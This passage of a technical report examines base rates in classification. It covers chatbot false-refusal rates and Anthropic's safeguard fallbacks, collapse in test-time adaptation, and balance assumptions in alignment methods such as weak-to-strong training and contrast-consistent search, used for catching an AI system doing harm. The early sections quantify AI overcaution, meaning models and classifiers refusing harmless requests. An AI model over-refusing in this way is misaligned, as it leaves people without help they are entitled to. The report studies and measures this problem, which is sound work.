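Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes 4,995 wrong refusals and at most 1,000 correct ones, so at least 83% of its refusals are wrong. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the same chatbot would make two or three wrong refusals and up to 500 correct ones.

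The table gives the best case for several false refusal rates, in which the chatbot refuses every harmful request.

| False refusal rate | Wrong refusals per million requests | Share of refusals that are right | Same share on a half-and-half test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99,900 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 17% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 67% | 99.95% |

Kasliwal and colleagues use their 10% ceiling to compare methods, and it would be a very poor target for a public chatbot. Even the model that refused 2.8% of harmless prompts would wrongly refuse about 28,000 prompts here and correctly refuse about 900.

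Balanced tests, in which half the prompts are harmful, help measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, because a random sample of 1,000 real requests would contain only about one. But overall accuracy on a balanced test can be misleading when choosing a model. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and 0.1%. On a balanced test, A is 98.5% accurate and B about 95%. In a million real requests, A would refuse 90 more harmful requests than B, but it would also refuse 18,981 more harmless ones. A is the better choice only if answering a harmful request is at least 211 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That may well be true for help with biological weapons, but it is hard to believe for rude jokes.

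Some test sets are even less like real traffic. Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model wrongly refused exactly half of the harmless ones. That 50% rate results from the test's design and doesn't indicate how often the model refuses ordinary users.

Small tests can't confirm that a model's false refusal rate is low. If a model answers all 500 harmless prompts in a test, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 6,000 wrong refusals per million harmless prompts.

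### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that their successor has a refusal rate of 0.05% on such queries. When Anthropic introduced the first version, it reported that the increase was not statistically significant.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted refusals as a share of all queries, not only harmless ones. These classifiers refused about 500 in a million queries, so they wrongly refused at most that many. The rate doesn't distinguish correct refusals from wrong ones, and it leaves out requests that Claude itself declined.

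Anthropic presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The new design may account for only part of it, because when Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the older type and held it to the 0.1% budget on WildChat, it refused just 0.073% of production traffic.

The new system has a second output rate that users never notice, the share of traffic its first stage flags. This stage, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system refuses roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can flag exchanges far more readily than the second.

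Later models had much higher rates. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively because the model was more capable in cybersecurity and biology. Requests that trigger the safeguards go to a weaker Claude model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback. The company said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of 20-request sessions would include at least one.

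Outside testers got very different figures for the same model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

| What the rate covers | Share with a fallback or refusal |
| --- | --- |
| Users' sessions, measured by Anthropic | under 5% |
| Tasks in a general index by Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions, tested by Vals AI | nearly 100% |

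These figures are consistent because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the same practice in cybersecurity, where the classifiers have a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks because a few might not be.

Under the cost rule from earlier in the report, if answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a system should refuse any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If falling back to a weaker model is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold for a fallback drops to about 0.2%. A wide margin can therefore be reasonable even when nearly everyone it affects is innocent.

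In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said these interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. In August 2026 it reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published the following month, applies the 85% figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also promises about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in an average session of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. This is a concept shift, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had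 become no more accurate.

Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

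A system card can report a low over-refusal rate even when fallbacks are frequent. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, although Fable 5's classifiers intervened on nearly all biology questions. The term "false positive" is also defined inconsistently, though the difference doesn't matter to a user with an ordinary question. The card for Fable 5.1 defines it as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block, which would exclude the safety margin, while the August announcement counts harmless requests inside the margin as false positives.

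### A tutor, an assistant and a laboratory

Suppose a company sets the same 0.5% refusal rate for three products. In a tutor for young children, perhaps 2% of requests call for a refusal, because the rules are strict and children ask about all kinds of things. The share might be 0.1% in a general assistant and 0.01% in a laboratory with vetted staff. With these illustrative shares, any model that met the target would have to answer some requests it should refuse in the tutor, and refuse some it should answer in the other two products.

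| Product | Requests that call for refusal | Best possible result at a 0.5% refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children's tutor | 2% | Answers 75% of the requests it should refuse |
| General assistant | 0.1% | 80% of refusals are wrong |
| Biology laboratory | 0.01% | 98% of refusals are wrong |

Separate rates for each product would solve only part of the problem, because the right answer to the same question also differs between products. A detailed question about how a virus enters cells may be routine for a laboratory assistant but out of place for a tutor. Anthropic handles this by offering one model with several sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 passes life sciences research questions to weaker models, while scientists who have completed a verification programme can put them to Mythos 5.1.

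An average across all users can hide a group that a system serves badly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. If one request in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, wrongly refusing those requests would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the chemists making them would be refused about a quarter of the time. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so limited ability was at least part of the cause.

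Refusal rates also depend on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models harmless labelling tasks and told each model to take on a persona, such as a person of a certain religion. On average, the models refused 1.4% of logic questions and 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was. Refusal rates for individual models on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% to 87%. Llama 2 models had the highest rates, and later Llama versions refused far less.

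### Answers that help in part

A refusal rate assumes that a model either answers or refuses. OpenAI moved away from this binary in 2025, when it introduced an approach called safe completions with GPT-5. This approach trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. For example, a model asked about a dangerous chemical reaction might explain the general principle and safety precautions but leave out quantities and conditions.

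Suppose 100 people ask borderline questions. An older model refuses 40 and answers 60 in full. A newer one refuses 5, answers 40 in full and gives partial answers to the other 55. The refusal rate has dropped from 40% to 5% if partial answers count as answers, but risen to 60% if they count as refusals. Neither rate measures whether the partial answers were useful to honest users or left out what a dangerous user would need. A better evaluation would grade each response for helpfulness and harm separately.

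A model's test results can depend on how evaluators count refusals. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included answers from the weaker fallback model and one that treated every refusal as a failure. In the *BioFirewall* tests, the measured share of toxins that a model caught could change roughly tenfold, depending on whether the researchers left refusals out or counted them as warnings.

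Software that detects refusals by their wording can mislabel answers as refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of how tests for bias treat refusals, checked 67 responses that a phrase filter had marked as refusals in one of its datasets. Four were substantive answers that contained a refusal phrase partway through. The error was small overall, but it accounted for the entire measured refusal rate of two models in that dataset, Gemma 3 and Mistral, which each had only one marked response. Partial answers seem especially likely to be mislabeled, since they often decline one thing and then help with another.

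### What a refusal budget should cover

One reason to set a budget for false refusals is that they are easy to ignore. A developer whose model answers one dangerous request may face a scandal, while thousands of people who get no help with their homework mostly just leave. Without a budget, a developer can also reach almost any refusal rate on harmful requests by making the model refuse more of everything. A fixed budget means the model can improve only by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues could compare their classifiers fairly because they held them to the same 0.1% budget on WildChat.

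The refusal budget should cover only refusals of harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, it makes about 1,400 refusals, a total rate of 0.14%. If harmful requests rise to 10,000 in a million, it makes about 9,500 refusals, 9,000 of them correct, and still refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. A cap of 0.14% on total refusals would then force the model to answer at least 8,600 of the 10,000 harmful requests. Such a cap has the same flaw as a fixed number of flags in moderation, where the limit at least reflects how much time human reviewers have.

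As in moderation, the operator should lower the threshold during such a surge. That would use up more of the budget for refusing harmless requests, so the operator may have reason to raise that budget for a while. The budget should also depend on the model's capabilities, since a harmful answer from a more capable model can do more damage.

The operator can't tell from the total number of refusals alone whether false refusals are still within budget. After news of an outbreak, harmless questions about a virus could raise refusals to the same 9,500 while harmful requests stay at 1,000. The false refusal rate would then be about 0.86%, or 17 times the budget. As with flagged posts, the operator would have to label a sample of the refusals to tell the two surges apart.

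## Fixing class shares while a model trains or adapts

A rate constraint can also shape what a model learns. Many models train partly on their own predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, because labels are scarce or the data have changed. In *test-time adaptation*, for example, a deployed image classifier keeps updating itself on the unlabelled photographs it receives. Training on a wrong pseudo-label can lead to more mistakes. In the worst case, called *collapse*, the model predicts only a few classes whatever the input. Researchers often try to prevent collapse by constraining the class shares.

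### Why models collapse

A common way to learn without labels is *entropy minimisation*, which trains a model to be more confident. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a score *p* it equals −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Minimising it pushes each score towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, even when that is wrong.

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that entropy minimisation raises accuracy over the first few steps but lowers it after many. Its effect also depends on the initial classifier. In one experiment in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), entropy minimisation from a poor initial classifier reduced accuracy to 67%.

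*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) proves that collapse is certain in a simplified case. The paper studies image pixels, but the argument applies equally well to posts. Suppose a classifier gives 900 posts a score of 0.35 and 100 posts a score of 0.65, and each update shifts the log-odds of all posts by the same amount. Each of the 900 posts pulls the shift down as strongly as each of the 100 pulls it up, so all the scores fall. As the 100 posts approach 0.5, their upward pull weakens, and once they fall below 0.5 they pull down as well. All 1,000 scores end up near zero. With 500 posts on each side the pulls would cancel, but any small disturbance would still start a collapse.

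The model is also unlikely to recover. The pull on a post is always towards more confidence, and it is about 30 times weaker at a score of 0.999 than at about 0.82, where it is strongest.

Real updates don't move every score equally, and Wang and colleagues note that imbalance alone doesn't guarantee collapse. But collapse did happen on photographs of skin lesions, where the lesion often fills only a small part of the image. Without adaptation, a model's outlines scored 0.486 on a measure of overlap with the true lesion, where 1 is perfect. One form of entropy minimisation lowered this to 0.427 and another to 0.006.

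Collapse can begin even when the classes are equally common. In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) adapted a model to noisy photographs with the same number of images in every class, and it still came to favour some classes heavily. The model predicts easily recognised classes more confidently, and training then reinforces those predictions.

### A penalty on the average prediction

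One remedy is to add a penalty for the gap between the model's average prediction and a target distribution. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) measure this gap with KL divergence in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*. A single batch of images may be too small to represent every class, so they keep a running average of the predictions, giving 90% of the weight to the previous average and 10% to the new batch.

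*Dist-PU* (2022) points out that a model can satisfy the penalty by giving every case the base rate as its score, like the calibrated but useless classifier from the first section. Training therefore also needs the confidence term to push scores toward 0 or 1, and the penalty keeps that term from pushing every score the same way.

When a class is rare, this check can be weak even if the target is right. If the target is 1% violations and the model stops flagging anything, the penalty is log(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01, compared with 0.69 for a target of 50%. The calibrated classifier from the earlier examples has an average entropy of about 0.024 and no penalty, so with equal weights on the two terms, this collapse would lower its total loss. Flagging the right 100 posts with certainty would lower the loss to zero, but training may not reach that solution.

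### Information maximisation

*Information maximisation* combines the two terms in one objective:

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The objective is high when the model is confident about each case but gives varied answers overall. It equals the mutual information between inputs and outputs, which measures how much the answer depends on the input. A collapsed model, which gives every case the same answer, scores zero.

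The objective has no explicit target, but it assumes that all classes are equally common. *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery* (Chiaroni, Dolz and colleagues, 2022) shows this. With *K* classes, the entropy of the average prediction is log *K* minus the KL divergence from the average to equal shares, so maximising the entropy is the same as applying the penalty above with a uniform target. *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021) proves for a related method that, with a uniform target, the best solution puts the same number of cases in each class, which rules out collapse. Users who know the shares can set a different target.

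Suppose one of ten posts breaks the rules. A model that confidently flags only that post scores 0.33 on the objective. If it also confidently flags four harmless posts, it scores 0.69, the maximum, although four of its ten answers are wrong.

Chiaroni and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the weight of each term. On a plant dataset with very uneven classes, their method classified 42.3% of images correctly, compared with 40.1% for standard information maximisation. The gap was larger on a dataset of 100 ordinary image classes, at 83.1% to 76.7%, so less bias towards equal class shares is probably not the only reason their method did better.

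### Sinkhorn balancing by hand

A developer can correct the pseudo-labels before the model trains on them, instead of adding a penalty. The Sinkhorn algorithm, which computes the KL projection described earlier, does this by rescaling a table of predictions.

Each cell in the table below gives a post's probabilities of being harmless and of breaking the rules. The original probabilities add up to 3 for harmless and 1 for rule-breaking, and the target is equal shares of 2 each.

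| Post | Original | Columns scaled | Rows scaled | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.31, 0.69 |
| Total | 3.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.09, 1.91 | 2.00, 2.00 |

To fix the columns, the algorithm multiplies every "harmless" entry by 2/3 and every "violating" entry by 2. The rows no longer add up to 1, so it divides each row by its sum. That disturbs the columns slightly, so it repeats both steps until the changes are negligible, which takes about three rounds here.

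Posts 3 and 4 now count as violations. If two of the four posts break the rules, the new targets may well be better than the old ones. If only one does, at least one of the new labels is wrong, and the model will train on it. With the correct target of 3 and 1, the algorithm would not have changed the table.

An older method, introduced in *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), stops after one round. They trained image classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their "distribution alignment" uses the same formula as Bayes reweighting, with the class shares among the labelled examples as the new base rates and the model's recent average predictions as the old ones. They trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Bridle, Heading and MacKay, who called a model "fair" if it predicted all classes equally often. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the error rate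 was 5.94% with alignment and 7.28% without it. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the test doesn't show what happens when the target is wrong.

### The SCALAR experiments

In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested SCALAR, their method for applying Sinkhorn balancing to a model that adapts to a stream of images.

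The system has two copies of an image classifier, a student and a teacher. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. SCALAR stores the teacher's last 1,024 predictions and balances them towards a target in five rounds. The student then trains with equal weight on the original and balanced predictions. The balancing adds no measurable running time.

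The images came from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The model processed the images one kind of damage at a time, without labels. To skew the class shares, Amar and Lindenbaum took 100 images from each of 50 classes and one image from each of the other 950, so the 50 common classes made up 84% of the images. They changed the common classes for each kind of damage.

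They compared no constraint, a uniform target of 0.1% for every class, and the correct class shares for each part of the stream. They also varied how fast the model adapted. At high speed, the learning rate was 20 times the low-speed rate, and the teacher followed the student more quickly. The table shows average error rates over three runs.

| Target | High speed | Medium speed | Low speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
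| None | 86.8% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Uniform | 48.1% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Correct | 46.1% | 42.5% | 48.2% |

At high speed, the unconstrained model collapsed in two of the three runs, and both targets prevented this. The effects of collapse lasted after the stream ended, when the unconstrained model misclassified 76.4% of undamaged photographs on average, compared with 21.1% after training with the uniform target. Sharpening the pseudo-labels without balancing them also led to collapse in two of three runs, so the benefit came from the balancing.

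At low speed, no run collapsed, and the uniform target raised the error by 1.6 percentage points. Even the correct target gave an error 0.7 points higher than no constraint, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

The uniform target was badly wrong, assigning 5% of the images to the 50 common classes instead of 84%. If the model's final answers had been forced to match those shares, at least 79% of them would have been wrong, by the floor described earlier. Its error rate could be as low as 48.1% because SCALAR constrains only part of what the student learns from, so the model can still predict the common classes more often than the target specifies.

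Comparing only the high-speed results overstates the constraint's benefit, because an operator could also prevent collapse by slowing adaptation. The unconstrained model at low speed did slightly better than the model with the uniform target at high speed. A fairer comparison uses the best result for each, 47.5% without a constraint and 42.9% with the uniform target. By letting the model adapt faster without collapsing, the constraint improved the best result by about 4.6 points.

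### Stability and information

A target for class shares can keep learning stable and, separately, provide information about which classes are common.

Even a wrong target can stabilise learning, because the correction gets stronger as a class's share of predictions grows. If one class takes up 10% of recent predictions and its target is 0.1%, the first round of balancing divides its column by 100. This interrupts the feedback that leads to collapse. At high speed, the uniform target removed 38.7 points of error, and the correct target removed only 2 more. The correction also holds back classes that really are common, which is why the uniform target did harm when the model was already stable.

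Base-rate information helped more when the same classes stayed common for longer. Amar and Lindenbaum tested this with another method, EATA, which already selects reliable and varied images to learn from. They ran it through the whole stream five times, with the same 50 classes common throughout. In a stricter test, they removed the other 950 classes. The table shows error rates on the fifth pass, averaged over three runs in the first row and two in the others.

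| Other 950 classes | Adaptation | No target | Uniform target | Correct target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | Fast | 78.6% | 48.7% | 43.3% |
| Absent | Cautious | 44.2% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| Absent | Fast | 76.9% | 52.9% | 37.3% |

With cautious adaptation, the unconstrained model gradually learned to concentrate on the 50 classes it was seeing, and its error fell from 51.2% on the first pass to 44.2% on the fifth. The uniform target slowed this down by continuing to assign images to classes that never appeared. With fast adaptation, the unconstrained model collapsed in one of two runs. The uniform target prevented collapse, but the error still rose slightly between the first and last pass. With the correct target, it fell from 54.6% to 37.3%, the best result of all. Knowing the right shares was worth more than 15 points here. (An operator who knew that only 50 classes could occur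 might also simply bar the model from answering with the other 950.)

These results come from artificial streams and a few runs each, and Amar and Lindenbaum warn that a uniform target can make performance worse when classes are unbalanced. They also propose a way to monitor for collapse without labels, the *effective number of classes*, which is the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. It is 1,000 if the model uses all 1,000 classes equally and falls as predictions concentrate. A low number doesn't always mean collapse, since even a perfect classifier would have an effective number of only about 124 on the skewed stream from the first experiment.

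Wang and colleagues stabilise learning without assuming any base rates. They select the most confident pixels from each predicted class and give the two groups equal weight in training, whatever their sizes. In the earlier example, the 100 high-scoring posts would count for as much as the 900 low-scoring ones, but half the posts would not have to be violations. The method fails if the model has stopped predicting one class, because that group is then empty.

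### When a case can have several labels

A uniform target causes a different problem when classes can overlap. A photograph can show a dog, a car and a person at once, so the model gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (Büyükbaş, Aptoula and colleagues, 2026) examines information maximisation in this setting.

With 20 exclusive classes, the entropy of the average prediction is highest when each class has a 5% share. With overlapping classes, developers usually compute the entropy separately for each class, and it is highest when the average probability of that class is 0.5. Maximizing entropy therefore pushes every class towards being present in half the images, which for 20 classes means an average of ten labels per image. In a clip art dataset that Büyükbaş and colleagues used, the average image has fewer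 than two.

The term nevertheless helped a little. Removing it lowered mean average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks images for each class, by 1.35 points when a model trained on photographs adapted to clip art and by 0.23 points in the other direction. On the clip art, the adapted model predicted an average of 1.20 labels per image, far fewer than ten and below the true average of 1.73. The term is only one of several influences on training, and the others evidently outweighed its wrong target.

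Büyükbaş and colleagues suggest replacing 0.5 with an estimate of each class's real frequency, but they haven't tested this. A model that adapts without access to its original data has few sources for that estimate besides its own predictions.

### Targets taken from pseudo-labels

Some methods do estimate the class shares from those predictions. *T-TIME* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts brain–computer interfaces, which infer from brain signals whether a user is imagining moving, say, the left or right hand. Users may not imagine both equally often, so a uniform target could be wrong. T-TIME counts the confident predictions for each class in recent data and relaxes the balance requirement for classes with high counts.

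Suppose a user imagines moving each hand equally often, but the model confidently predicts "left" eight times and "right" twice. T-TIME adds a small constant to each count. If the constant is 1, the penalty is lowest when the average predictions are in a ratio of 9 to 3, or 75% left and 25% right. This target mostly preserves the model's bias, which a uniform target would have counteracted. If the model drifts further left, the target shifts left too. Estimating the target this way avoids imposing a wrong base rate but gives up much of the protection against collapse.

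Ma and colleagues also keep a running estimate of the model's predictions, but they use it in the opposite way, to penalise classes the model has predicted often. On the balanced set of noisy photographs, replacing part of the standard entropy objective with this penalty raised accuracy from 53.1% to 58.1% for one model. The penalty maximises the entropy of the average prediction, which favours equal class shares, although Ma and colleagues say their method needs no assumption about those shares.

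Pseudo-labels can also hide a change in the base rates. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, made one class increasingly common in a stream of damaged CIFAR-10 images. At first the model's average prediction moved away from equal shares, as it should. But once the common class was more than about 50 times as frequent as each of the others, the average moved back towards equal shares while accuracy kept falling, because its predictions for most images had become uncertain, with probability spread across the classes. As a result, the average prediction at an imbalance of 5,000 to 1 could look the same as it would with balanced classes.

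Jang and Chung therefore also track how confident the predictions are. Before deployment, they train a small correction module on labelled batches with many different class mixes, so that it learns which errors occur with each mix. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, this raised accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images by 18.1 percentage points.

Agreement between a model and its own pseudo-labels is weak evidence that adaptation is working. Büyükbaş and colleagues tested a training term that pulls each image towards a typical example of its predicted class. On two of five tasks, the term clearly improved performance and increased agreement with the true labels more than agreement with the model's own predictions. On the other three, agreement with the model's predictions rose more, and the term made no clear difference or did harm. These results are only suggestive because each task was run once. Comparing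 the two kinds of agreement also requires true labels, which the model doesn't have while it adapts.

Büyükbaş and colleagues suggest starting with expectation-maximisation methods, like the algorithm of Saerens and colleagues, to get better estimates of the class shares. But that algorithm assumes label shift, where the class shares change and the images within each class don't, and developers usually turn to test-time adaptation because those images have changed. Labelling a small random sample of the new data would give target shares that don't depend on the model's predictions. With 50 common classes and 950 rare ones, a few hundred labels could be enough to identify the common classes, but not to measure the exact shares of the rare ones.

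## Balance assumptions in alignment methods with weak or missing labels

A labelled sample is the most reliable source for a base rate, but for some questions nobody can supply the labels. For example, people may not be able to tell whether a million lines of AI-written code contain a hidden flaw. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, look for ways to train models on such questions.

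A model trained on easier questions could learn to give true answers or to give answers that people would accept as true, because the two are the same wherever people judge correctly. A method needs some further assumption to pick out the true answers. Several methods have relied, openly or not, on the assumption that the two possible answers to a question, such as yes and no, are about equally common.

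### Half of every batch

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" model on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels was recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap.

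With ordinary training, the student copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's score, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student's score, student's hard label)

CE is cross-entropy, a form of log-loss that also works when the target is a probability. The hard label is 1 if the student's score is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

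With a fixed threshold, this term could cause collapse, as entropy minimisation can. Burns and colleagues instead reset *t* for every batch so that exactly half the examples get a hard label of 1. This suited their data, because they had converted 22 language datasets to yes-or-no questions and roughly balanced the classes. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The balancing step probably contributed little to this gain, because it had a small or neutral effect in most cases and a significant benefit in only a few.

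Suppose instead that 5 of the 100 pieces of code in a batch have a security flaw. The supervisor scores the flawed ones 0.90 and the sound ones 0.05, and the student ranks all the flawed ones at the top. Training with this loss is equivalent to using the weighted average of the supervisor's label and the hard label as the target. The table shows these targets for α = 0.75.

| Code | Number | Supervisor's label | Hard label | Training target |
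| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Sound, in the student's top half | 45 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Sound, in the student's bottom half | 50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The half rule gives 45 wrong hard labels, the fewest possible under the error floor described earlier. The student learns to flag almost half of the sound code, even though the supervisor labelled all of it correctly. The targets average 40%, eight times the true rate.

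Burns and colleagues note that they chose one half to reflect the class shares in their data, and that with other shares the value should come from the supervisor's predictions. In this example those predictions average 9.25%, so the rule would mark about 9 pieces of code as flawed, 4 of them wrongly. That is far fewer than the 45 wrongly marked when the share is set to one half, but the result depends on the supervisor's calibration. Small batches cause errors even when the share is right. If 5% of all code is flawed, about one in five batches of 32 contains no flawed code, and any hard label of "flawed" in such a batch is wrong.

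Burns and colleagues also report negative results with confidence losses on highly imbalanced training data, and when they left out the balancing step.

Balanced classes don't guarantee success either. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, retested the confidence loss on balanced questions, with GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter student. On science questions, the loss raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's own 64.9%. With a stronger supervisor, the loss helped on BoolQ too. A student that has learned little from poor labels may become more confident in wrong answers, and a correct class share can't fix how it ranks the examples.

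### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. It turns each question into two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

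CCS then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that converts the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true. If *p*₊ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*₋ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term requires one of them to be near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

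A probe that detects only the final word could reduce this loss to zero by giving every "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "No" statement a probability of 0. It would then answer "yes" to every question.

Burns and colleagues close the loophole by *normalising* the activations before training the probe. They subtract the average activation of all "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" statements. This largely removes the effect of the final word, which is the same throughout each group. The effect of truth remains if some questions have the answer "yes" and others "no", because truth then varies within each group.

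This step introduces the balance assumption. Suppose the model's activations contain a truth signal that is 1 higher for the "Yes" version than for the "No" version when the right answer is yes, and 1 lower when it is no. Normalising subtracts the average difference over all questions from each question's difference, leaving the values shown in the table.

| Questions with the answer "yes" | Signal when the answer is yes | Signal when the answer is no | Variance of the signal |
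| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 95% | +0.1 | −1.9 | 0.19 |
| 99% | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

If the correct answer is always "yes", whether an answer is true depends only on its final word, so normalising away the final word removes truth too. If it is "yes" 99% of the time, some signal survives, but it varies so little that the probe may well pick up something else. CCS therefore needs both answers to be reasonably common, which is a softer assumption than the half-batch rule because it doesn't force half the answers to be "yes".

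Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with balanced labels. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers. The direct answers also benefited from a balance assumption, because the researchers had moved the threshold until half of them were positive. Without that adjustment, their accuracy was 62.8%. Imposing the correct rate on the direct answers therefore added 4.4 points, about as much as the further 4.0 points gained by using CCS. Misleading prompts also affected CCS less. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

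Even on balanced data, the probe may find something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalising removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent one could be, for example, whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with the answer, rather than truth.

### The 2026 stress test

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several related methods on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods didn't have access to the labels or the percentages. A developer who wants to catch an AI system doing harm would probably have imbalanced data, with many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones.

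Each method then had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones in a test set. The researchers measured this with the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here is the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. A random ranking gets 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the test set's base rate, so a low value means the method learned a poor ranking.

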